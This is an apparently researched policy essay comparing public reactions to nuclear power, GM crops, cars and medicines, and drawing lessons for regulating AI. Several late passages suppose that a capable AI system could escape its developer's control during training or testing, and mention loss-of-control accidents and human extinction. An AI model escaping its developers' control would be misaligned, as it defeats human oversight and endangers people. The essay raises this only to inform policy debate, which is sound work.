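Nuclear power began with wide public support. In a 1956 poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they would not be afraid of a plant in their community (Walker, 2004, *Three Mile Island*). Utilities ordered 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968 and a record 44 in 1973, when the government expected more than 1,000 to be running by 2000.

But customers had little reason to care whether their electricity came from uranium or coal. It worked equally well either way, and the United States had plenty of coal. Nuclear plants caused much less air pollution than coal plants, but people couldn't tell when this had kept them from getting sick.

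The danger of nuclear power was easier to imagine. Americans had heard scientists argue for years about radioactive fallout from bomb tests, and many of them associated power stations with bombs. In a 1975 poll, 39 per cent thought a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion, which is physically impossible.

The opposition began with small groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only 200 to 300 members, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a reactor core from melting. It got little press coverage, so in 1972 it recruited Ralph Nader, who was famous for his car safety campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental group with 140,000 members, endorsed a moratorium in 1974. Nader wanted to shut every plant, while the Union of Concerned Scientists preferred tight restrictions and a gradual phase-out.

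Opponents of nuclear power lost most of the early votes. In 1976 Californians rejected limits on nuclear power by two to one, and voters in six other states also turned down restrictions. Yet by late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun, and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. The industry was shrinking while most Americans still told pollsters they wanted it to grow.

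### Weak demand or the accident

Forty per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident usually blamed for the industry's decline, the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 (Hultman and Koomey, 2013, *Three Mile Island*).

In an earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) put more weight on demand and borrowing costs. Growth in electricity use slowed from about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis to about 3 per cent by the late 1970s. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30 and 41 per cent more. Interest rates then reached about 20 per cent. At that rate, a utility that had borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor would owe another $200 million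 for every year of delay. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

The accident did change public opinion, even though it released little dangerous radiation and most later studies found no clear effect on cancer rates. Walker reports that the share of Americans who approved of building more plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent a week after the accident. A protest in Washington that May drew at least 65,000 people.

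*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the Three Mile Island accident caused most of the decline in American nuclear construction. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. The paper also compares the United States with a group of other countries, weighted to match its earlier growth, and estimates that it would have 200 more reactors today without the accident. That estimate also captures the effects of anything else that hit the United States harder than those countries after 1979, which could include its surplus of power stations.

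Weak demand better explains the lack of new orders, because orders had almost stopped before the accident. The accident probably helped end projects already under way. New safety rules delayed construction, and delays were ruinous at such high interest rates.

### Chernobyl and its beneficiaries

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radiation across much of Europe. Thirty-one workers died soon afterwards, and about 130,000 people had to leave their homes permanently. In an American poll the following month, 78 per cent opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States, but respondents also opposed closing the existing plants, by 54 per cent to 41. Many people were evidently willing to give up future reactors but wanted to keep the ones they already used.

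In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared how many operating reactors were added per year before and after Chernobyl in each of the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They also separated the 15 countries that were firmly democratic in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, from the other 19.

| Countries | Change in reactors added per country per year | Same, adjusted for income per person |
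|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 |
| 19 others | No clear change | −0.28 |

The slowdown was much greater in democracies, as one would expect if public fear affected policy. But Makarin and colleagues counted reactors when they began operating, often many years after a utility had ordered them. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* notes that New York's Shoreham plant took 12 years to complete and California's Diablo Canyon took 17. A reactor may therefore be missing from the 1990 figures because of a decision made in the 1970s. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) found that countries build reactors faster when oil is expensive, so cheap oil may have caused some of the slowdown.

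The study's more original evidence concerns companies and workers who competed with nuclear power. After Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel firms increased their campaign donations by about 40 per cent relative to other firms, mainly because more of them began to donate. Members of Congress who had received more of this money were then more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. Before the accident, the donations had no such association with anti-nuclear votes. Newspapers that had depended more on fossil-fuel advertising also published more articles critical of nuclear power.

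In Britain, the government had defeated a long miners' strike a year before the accident and saw nuclear power as a way to rely less on coal. After the accident, Members of Parliament (MPs) sponsored by mining unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about one and a half a year relative to their colleagues. The average MP made one such speech every four years. MPs sponsored by other unions did not make more anti-nuclear speeches, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health in general, so a new concern for public safety probably does not explain the increase.

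The findings fit Olson's theory, since coal companies and miners had a concentrated interest in fewer reactors. The accident gave them an argument that the public would listen to. But the findings do not show how many reactors the fossil-fuel lobby stopped. Speeches alone do not cancel reactors, and firms may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

The people who lost from the slowdown had no such organisation. Makarin and colleagues estimate that it led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more coal, which polluted the air. They warn readers not to take the figure literally, and it assumes that the earlier pace of construction would have continued for 38 years. Even a tenth of that loss would be enormous, and almost nobody blamed it on the lack of reactors. Countries also kept old reactors running for longer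 instead of replacing them with safer designs, so the restraint may have increased some dangers.

### Why France kept building

France had 43 reactors in 1985, more than any country except the United States, and kept adding to them after Chernobyl. By the end of the century it had nearly 60, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity.

French people were afraid of nuclear power too. In 1977 tens of thousands of them marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville, and one protester died in clashes with the police. President François Mitterrand cancelled a bitterly contested plant in Brittany after his election in 1981, but continued most of the programme.

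France differed from the United States mainly in having fewer alternatives to nuclear power. It had little oil or gas and a declining coal industry, so building fewer reactors would have meant importing more fuel, whose price had soared in 1973. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown in nuclear investment after Chernobyl was more pronounced in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. French voters, like Americans, could not tell nuclear electricity from any other kind, but they had lived through an oil crisis, and their government presented reactors as the way to avoid another.

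Opponents also had fewer points at which they could block a plant. One state-owned company built nearly all the reactors to a few standard designs, and the national government made the main decisions. Towns that accepted a plant gained a large new source of tax revenue. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, finds that the economics of nuclear plants around the world are sensitive to political decentralisation. In the extreme case of Shoreham, the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the finished plant never entered commercial service.

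The French case is limited evidence because France had begun most of these reactors before Chernobyl. It mainly shows a government completing a programme despite public fear. Italy, a neighbouring democracy that also imported most of its energy, voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its last reactors by 1990. It has since imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear.

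Nuclear power has regained support as energy has become a more urgent concern. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes renewed interest in reactors since the war began. The Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype* reports that large technology companies are signing long-term contracts for nuclear electricity and investing in firms that develop smaller reactors. Fear of nuclear accidents could still return. Hinderstein (2026) writes of Chernobyl that "a nuclear accident anytime is a nuclear accident for all time".

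### Europe's halt on GM crops

American farmers began planting GM soya and maize widely in 1996. The soya survived a common weedkiller and the maize killed insect pests, so farmers saved work and money. Shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same and cost about as much as before.

The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe from America in the autumn of 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people through beef. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had tried to feed his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but Europeans had just learned that officials could be wrong about food safety. American exporters also mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, which goes into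 many processed foods, so worried shoppers could not easily avoid it.

Greenpeace and other environmental groups protested at the ports and pressured food companies. A few supermarket chains sold much of Europe's food, so the groups could focus on persuading those chains instead of millions of individual shoppers. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and most of its larger rivals followed within about a year. Supermarkets lost almost nothing by refusing GM ingredients, because no customer had asked for them and suppliers could buy non-GM soya elsewhere. Any chain that kept them risked losing customers to one that did not.

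Governments then stopped approving the crops. The EU issued its last approval in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Governments could halt approvals without a law because companies needed permission to sell a new GM crop, so doing nothing kept it off the market.

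The halt ended in May 2004, when the EU allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn under its new rules. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe had delayed approvals without justification. European farmers still grow very little GM food, and since 2015 individual EU countries have been able to ban growing GM crops. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year, which livestock farmers rely on as cheap feed. Shops do not have to label meat and milk from animals fed on it. The restraint has therefore been weakest where an organised group felt the benefit and shoppers could not tell that GM crops were involved.

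### Paarlberg's comparison with medicines

In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that Europeans rejected GM crops because they had nothing to gain from them. The first crops benefited seed companies and farmers. Farmers were a small share of Europe's population and already highly productive, while shoppers saw no improvement in price, taste or nutrition. Shoppers could refuse the crops without giving anything up, so even a speculative risk was enough to make them do so. European scientific authorities had found no new danger to health from the GM foods on the market.

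The same people, under many of the same governments, rejected GM food but accepted medicines made with the same technique. In 1982 American and British regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, and other drugs and vaccines followed. On the evidence Paarlberg cites, medicines are riskier than GM foods because they have known side effects, but patients could feel the benefits. European surveys in the 1990s found much more support for medical uses of genetic modification than for GM food.

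GM medicines and GM crops differed in more than their benefits. Patients choose a medicine with a doctor's advice, after it has been tested on people, while shoppers were eating GM soya without knowing it. Bacteria that make insulin stay in a sealed tank, but crops grow in open fields and can spread pollen to neighbouring farms. A cautious person could therefore accept the insulin and oppose the maize even if she gained equally from both.

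The German chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make GM insulin near Frankfurt, but local opponents and the courts delayed production until 1998. German diabetics could meanwhile use GM insulin from abroad. Their need for the drug kept it available but did not prevent the delay to the factory.

One GM food also complicates Paarlberg's argument. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes at a lower price per gram than ordinary purée. It sold well, which supports the view that people will accept GM food when it benefits them. But the chains withdrew it during the alarm over GM food in 1999. The saving of a few pence was too small for anyone to defend, and shoppers could buy ordinary purée from the same shelf.

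American shoppers gained no more from genetically modified crops than Europeans did, yet by 1999 about half the soya grown in the United States was genetically modified. Lack of benefit therefore cannot by itself explain Europe's halt. Americans had not recently been through a food scandal on the scale of mad cow disease, and American farmers were an organised group that profited from the crops. Paarlberg's argument better explains why a public that was already frightened had no reason to hold back from opposing them.

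Another objection is that the halt protected European farmers from foreign competition. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued that these farmers could do better by keeping American GM produce out than by growing GM crops themselves. This may help explain why governments kept the halt for so long, but it does not explain the supermarkets' decisions, since supermarkets would have profited from cheaper ingredients. As with coal and reactors, a group that stood to lose money could campaign alongside people who feared the technology.

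### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Technology | Who felt the benefit | What made the risk salient | Who organised against it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Utilities more than customers | Bomb tests, then accidents | Environmental groups, fossil-fuel interests | Coal |
| French nuclear power | A country short of fuel | Bomb tests, then accidents | Environmental and local groups | Imported fuel |
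| GM crops in Europe | Farmers, mostly abroad | Mad cow disease | Environmental groups, then retailers | Ordinary crops |
| GM medicines | Patients | No comparable event | Few groups, mostly local | Older medicines, if any |
| AI | Companies and users | No lasting event so far | Mostly neighbours of data centres | Human workers, for many tasks |

A chatbot resembles GM insulin more than GM maize because its users know what it does for them. American users in Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey also valued generative AI at far more than anyone could save by buying GM tomato purée. By Paarlberg's reasoning, a ban on AI services would meet much more resistance than Europe's halt on GM crops did.

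A halt to training more capable systems is closer to a halt on new reactors than to a shutdown of existing ones. After Chernobyl, most Americans opposed new plants, and most also wanted to keep the old ones. Voters could take the same view of AI and support a limit on future systems despite the gains they already enjoy. The insulin factory and the local votes on data centres also suggest that people can rely on a product and still refuse to have it made nearby.

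The cases also suggest who might join people who fear AI. Coal miners had a reason to oppose reactors because coal was the alternative to nuclear power, and workers whose tasks AI can do have a similar reason to oppose AI. Translators and accountants could use an AI accident to argue for limits, as the miners' MPs used Chernobyl to argue against reactors. But a translator gains nothing from a limit on AI in accountancy. No industry as rich as oil and coal stands to lose from AI as a whole, and many of the largest companies are AI customers.

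AI companies also have a legal advantage that GM crop companies lacked. European governments could stop a crop by withholding approval, whereas American opponents of AI have to get a new law through Congress. If companies needed a licence before training a more capable system, supporters of restraint would have the advantage, because they could win by blocking the licence. The parallel with retailers is weaker, because a few large buyers, such as hospital groups or school systems, could refuse AI products that customers distrusted only if they could do without them as easily as supermarkets did without GM soya.

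Campaigners against nuclear power were helped by the industry's financial problems, because it had overbuilt just as demand slowed and interest rates rose. Opponents of AI would have to succeed without that help while AI remains profitable. If investors lost confidence in AI, a campaign against it might appear to succeed for similar reasons, but development could resume once investment returned.

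AI's range of uses makes it harder to restrain than nuclear power or GM crops. Buyers of either could get nearly the same electricity or crop another way. A limit on training AI could affect drug research, software, banking and schools at once. People in each field would object, and few of them would have a substitute that served all their purposes.

Borders also matter more for AI than for nuclear power. Italy could close its reactors and buy French electricity, and a country that banned training advanced AI could likewise use foreign systems. Closing the reactors would spare Italians most of the risk of an accident at home, but the training ban would do little for someone who feared losing control of AI, because a system trained abroad could endanger her too.

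Europe also gave up little military strength by refusing GM maize. Public fear of civilian reactors never made the United States, Britain or France give up nuclear weapons or nuclear-powered submarines. Armed forces can use many of the same AI systems as businesses, so a limit on training those systems would restrict both. Governments that let voters or supermarkets decide about maize would be much less willing to let them decide about AI if they thought delay would help a rival's army.

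## Cars and medicines

People used cars and medicines every day and knew what they gained from them. Few Americans would have noticed if their electricity had stopped coming from uranium, and few Europeans missed genetically modified maize. Cars and medicines also killed enough people to alarm the public, and governments responded with safety rules, but people kept buying more of both. If voters come to value AI as they valued cars, these two histories may be a better guide than nuclear power to what would follow an AI disaster.

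### The Cincinnati vote on speed governors

Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes how angry the deaths made people who thought of the street as a place to walk and let their children play. Safety parades included cars dressed up as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to dead children.

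Judges, juries, police and newspapers mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1923 a New York judge said that "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all", as Norton recounts in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. Cities had speed limits of around ten miles an hour but could hardly enforce them, so many people wanted every car to have a governor, a device that limits its speed. When a magazine surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

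In June 1922 a committee in Cincinnati announced that it would collect signatures for a vote on an ordinance requiring every car in the city to carry a governor limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* lists the members as a lawyer, two railway employees, a postman and the president of a rubber company. Their whole budget, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the city's population.

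Local car businesses were terrified and organised a campaign against the ordinance. It raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large companies, and won the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would build a wall around Cincinnati, because visitors' cars had no governors. Estate agents predicted that property values would fall sharply, and insurers predicted that premiums would rise sharply. Opponents also pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill in neutral as fast as the wheels would turn. Supporters ran smaller advertisements telling people that their vote might save their own lives or their children's.

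In November 1923, 14,012 people voted for the ordinance and 92,427 against. At least two-thirds of the people who had signed the petition did not vote for it. Some may have been unable to vote or stayed at home, but many must have changed their minds or never felt strongly about it.

The opponents' money probably helped, though they spent only about seven cents for each vote cast. The ordinance would also have taken away much of the reason to buy a car, its speed advantage over a horse. But the United States had only one motor vehicle for every seven or eight people in 1923, so many no voters probably did not drive. The campaign had warned them of other losses, such as fewer customers and lower home values. It could make these threats because the ordinance applied to only one city, much as opponents of a national limit on AI can warn that business will go abroad.

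Cars killed 103 people in Cincinnati that year, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934.

### How the blame moved to pedestrians

According to Norton, the Cincinnati petition did more than anything else to convince the motor industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for. As long as the public held drivers responsible for every death, another city might try the same thing.

The industry's main weapon was the word "jaywalker". A jay was an unsophisticated person from the country, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motor clubs and safety campaigners used the word for anyone who crossed a street between junctions. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and in a New York parade a slow-moving Ford repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. In Los Angeles, the local automobile club helped introduce a 1925 traffic code that fined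 people for crossing in the wrong place. At first the police blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, so that passers-by would laugh. Other cities copied the code.

The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, also tried to influence newspaper coverage. It gave reporters blank forms for recording accidents, decided from the completed forms who was to blame, and sent the papers its statistics. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents.

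Public anger about cars thus led to rules for pedestrians. Many people had died, the victims were identifiable, and nobody doubted that cars had killed them. The industry still shifted the blame by arguing about who had been careless. After an accident, AI companies could similarly try to blame the user who gave the system its instructions.

### General Motors and the law of 1966

For the next four decades, the industry supported better roads and more careful drivers while it built faster cars. In 1956 Ford advertised a model with extra safety features, but it sold poorly, and manufacturers concluded that safety did not sell. Specialists already knew how to make cars safer, as Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, argued in a 1959 article. Moynihan hired Ralph Nader as a part-time government consultant in 1964, according to *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history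 (Weingroff, 2021).

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, moved the blame for crashes from the driver back to the car. Nader accepted that people would always make mistakes and argued that manufacturers should design cars to protect them when they did. The first chapter attacked the Corvair, a General Motors (GM) model that tended to spin and roll over. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings on traffic safety eight months before the book appeared, so Nader had somewhere to present his case. Forty-six witnesses eventually testified, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

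The book sold modestly until GM made Nader famous. The company, which faced more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair, hired detectives to look into Nader's politics, friends and sex life. The Pop History Dig reports that the detectives contacted almost 60 friends and relatives, pretending Nader was being considered for a job. In February 1966 two men followed Nader into a Senate office building. When Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about it, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." GM's president apologised at a televised hearing in March, and Nader appeared on all three national news programmes that evening.

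The scandal helped supporters strengthen the bill. President Lyndon Johnson's version would have allowed the government to set safety standards but not required it to. Ribicoff objected, and the Senate committee made the standards mandatory despite the industry's opposition, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Nobody in either chamber voted against the car safety law. New cars soon had to have seat belts, headrests, shatter-resistant windscreens and steering wheels that absorbed some of the impact of a crash. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at GM during the hearings, said 50 years later that he disliked both Nader and the book, but that government definitely had a role to play in car safety.

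The law did not stop the growth in driving, as figures from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) show.

| Year | Registered vehicles | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 15 million | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1966 | 94 million | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 156 million | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 221 million | 41,945 | 1.53 |
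| 2024 | 298 million | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The number of vehicles has more than tripled since 1966, while the death rate has fallen by 78 per cent. It fell again in 2025, to 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). These figures do not show how many lives the law saved, because the rate was already falling by about 3.2 per cent a year between 1923 and 1965, faster than the fall of about 2.6 per cent a year since 1966.

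Unlike the Cincinnati ordinance, the law let people drive as fast as before, and drivers gave up almost nothing they valued. Its costs fell first on manufacturers. Because it applied to the whole country, no city risked losing trade to its neighbours.

### A poisonous elixir and a bill already written

In the 1930s an American company could legally sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the weak law of 1906, and it took five years and a day to pass. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by the legal scholar David Cavers, calls this a campaign of attrition. There was seldom much doubt that Congress would pass something, but the bill's supporters had to stop opponents from removing the parts that mattered.

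By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disagreements, but the bill had stalled. That summer the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

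The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. It could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

Sulfanilamide itself had saved many lives, including that of President Franklin Roosevelt's son, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018). Congress left the drug legal and added a section to Copeland's bill requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

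The disaster shaped both the timing and the content of the law, whose section on new drugs was a response to it. But Congress could act so quickly only because Copeland and his allies, with support from women's organisations, had spent years working on the rest of the bill. The FDA's commissioner pointed out that another drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for several years. Those deaths had not been enough to pass the bill, perhaps because they were spread over a longer period.

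### Thalidomide and Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver's main concern was the price of medicines. His bill to increase competition among drug companies and tighten control over them lacked support in the Senate until news spread about thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. The drug had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about its effects to revive the bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Congress passed the bill in October.

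The United States had largely escaped the disaster. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to hold up thalidomide's approval because she was not satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. But the company that wanted to sell it had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials. About 20,000 Americans took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom reported having babies with deformities.

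The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time. The law also gave the FDA authority over trials on patients.

Most of this came from Kefauver's bill and the long argument over it, not from the lessons of thalidomide. Requiring proof that drugs worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. The disaster was also not enough to pass everything Kefauver wanted. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the measures meant to lower prices. The prepared bill was therefore as important as the disaster, but legislators mainly passed the parts they could present as a response to it. If a campaign's bill combined limits on AI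 training with support for displaced workers, an accident involving loss of control of an AI system might help pass the limits but not the support for workers.

### Whether the 1962 law slowed new drugs

Companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He concluded that the law, which was meant to make medicines safer, had cost patients more than it saved them.

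Other researchers doubt that the law caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. The law may therefore explain roughly half of the American decline. Some of the lost drugs would also have been of no value to patients. The FDA had experts review about 3,400 products that it had allowed before 1962, and eventually classed about 1,050 as ineffective.

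Strict drug laws are still disputed. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) says the 1938 and 1962 laws came from "regulatory panic" and made drug development inefficient. It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, so the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a review of failures in drug development, reports the opposing argument that strict rules make companies choose their drug candidates more carefully, so more of them succeed.

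Historians disagree about who benefited from the FDA's new powers. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* reviews a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in which FDA officials take every opportunity to extend their influence. An article in Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, argues instead that Congress never gave the FDA enough money to do its new work, so the agency came to rely on the companies it regulated.

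### When approval before sale becomes restraint

The public is much more likely to notice when a drug agency approves a harmful drug than when it delays a good one. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 people a year, and the FDA spends two years checking it. About 2,000 people die who might have lived, but their families don't know which drug would have saved them. If the FDA approves a drug that kills 100 people, their families know whom to blame. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

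Even so, approval before sale has not held medicine back the way Europe held back modified crops. It keeps individual drugs off the market, sometimes for years, while companies develop others. They can do this because they know how to meet the standard, which is to give the drug to some patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients who did not get it. Patients who want new treatments also press for faster decisions. More than half of the products the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 used a special designation or a faster route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

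For AI, the same rule could act as a halt until researchers could prove that a system much more capable than people would stay under control. Supporters of restraint might win such a law more easily than an outright ban, because voters already accept the principle for medicines and would keep the AI services they have. But the longer the wait, the more reason companies and users would have to demand an easier test, and a legislature could turn the halt back into ordinary safety regulation by lowering the standard.

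Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some of the harm. Thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans in trials while the FDA was still considering it. An AI system could likewise escape its developer's control during training or while employees were testing it, before the company asked to sell it. To prevent that, developers would need approval before they trained the system.

### A popular drug that governments banned

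Cars and medicines suggest that when people feel a technology's benefits, their alarm leads to safety regulation rather than restraint. Thalidomide itself is a counterexample. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and that it was one of the best-selling drugs in the world. Its users felt its benefits because it helped them sleep or stopped their nausea. Yet it disappeared from most markets soon after its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and hardly anyone defended it.

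Patients could easily give up thalidomide because doctors had other sedatives to prescribe, and because no one would accept such injuries to a child in exchange for better sleep. The FDA approved the drug in 1998, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women, because researchers had found that it could treat a painful complication of leprosy for which patients had few good alternatives.

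Because users can easily switch chatbots, a disaster might likewise lead to a ban on a single AI system. That ban would do little to address fears about the next, more capable system.

### Problems with choosing four cases

Nuclear power, genetically modified crops, cars and medicines fit the idea that benefits people can feel prevent restraint, but four cases are so few that many other ideas can fit them too. If a coin toss decided whether each of the four had some characteristic, the results would match all four outcomes one time in 16. Out of 32 explanations generated this way, about two would fit by luck.

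The number of buyers could also explain these cases. A few dozen electricity companies decided whether to order reactors, and a few supermarket chains decided whether to stock genetically modified food, whereas millions of people bought cars and medicines. AI has millions of users, but only a few companies train the most capable systems, so it is unclear what this explanation implies for AI.

The choice of cases also tends to exaggerate the power of disasters. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin observe that scholars now routinely say that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. But a historian who starts with a famous law and looks for the disaster before it will miss the disasters that changed nothing. A fairer test would list every disaster above a certain size and count how many led to restraint, to safety regulation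 or to no new law. It would also include harmful products that were widely used before governments restricted them, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

None of the four histories involved a danger that could have killed everyone. The six gallons of elixir that inspectors failed to recover killed more than 100 people, but the country survived and passed a law. Americans could also learn from thalidomide because most of its victims were in other countries. Even then, getting from the 1906 law to the 1962 law took 56 years and two disasters, and each law left gaps that people discovered only when something else went wrong. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the law that had failed to prevent it. Any rule against that danger would have to follow a smaller accident, or a warning that people believed before anyone had died.

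## What lawmakers do when AI becomes a leading issue

Few voters made AI their main issue in November 2026, but it had already alarmed many members of Congress. That summer, several AI incidents and whistleblower accounts had led senators of both parties to start drafting safety laws. Such attention may well weaken AI companies' influence over policy, which is why supporters of restraint tend to welcome it. But Congress could still pass a law that doesn't address the danger they care about, or pass no law at all.

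### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines how public attention affects business influence. It compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. These rules affected who controlled some of the world's largest companies, but few voters followed them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

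Olson's theory would explain this by how well managers organise. Culpepper adds that politicians win no votes by mastering a technical subject nobody cares about, so they defer to managers' expertise. Journalists often do the same, and governments leave many details to informal committees on which managers sit. All these advantages shrink once the public is watching, because politicians can then win votes by opposing managers. Executive pay attracted far more public anger than takeovers did. In 2005, after many German companies ignored a voluntary code, Germany passed a law requiring listed companies to publish each top executive's pay.

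Business can still win a public fight, as Uber did in California. But the theory suggests, as Olson's did, that AI companies will do best on obscure details, such as the definition of a "frontier model" or the qualifications of an auditor. It doesn't imply that either the public or campaigners will get the policy they want.

### Leicht's case against seeking attention

Anton Leicht accepts that AI will become prominent and that this will build pressure for regulation, but he argues in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that the resulting policy will have little to do with AI. People struggle to tell what AI has done, so once they worry about AI taking jobs, they will blame it for unemployment of any kind.

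Politicians fit AI into what they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders has long opposed corporate power and now wants a pause, while Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has long attacked large technology companies, now criticizes AI laboratories. How hard such politicians push will depend on the state of the economy and on whether AI still helps them make their main point, neither of which AI policy specialists control.

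For some policies this doesn't matter much. Leicht thinks that large-scale redistribution to displaced workers could never pass without public pressure, and that a roughly right version would be good enough. Safety rules for the most advanced systems need more precision, because a badly designed rule could be worse than none. Heavy restrictions on release, for example, might lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. Lawmakers might also base a rule on technical details that soon change. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, a bill that took two years to pass would apply to systems 64 times as capable as those that existed when it was introduced.

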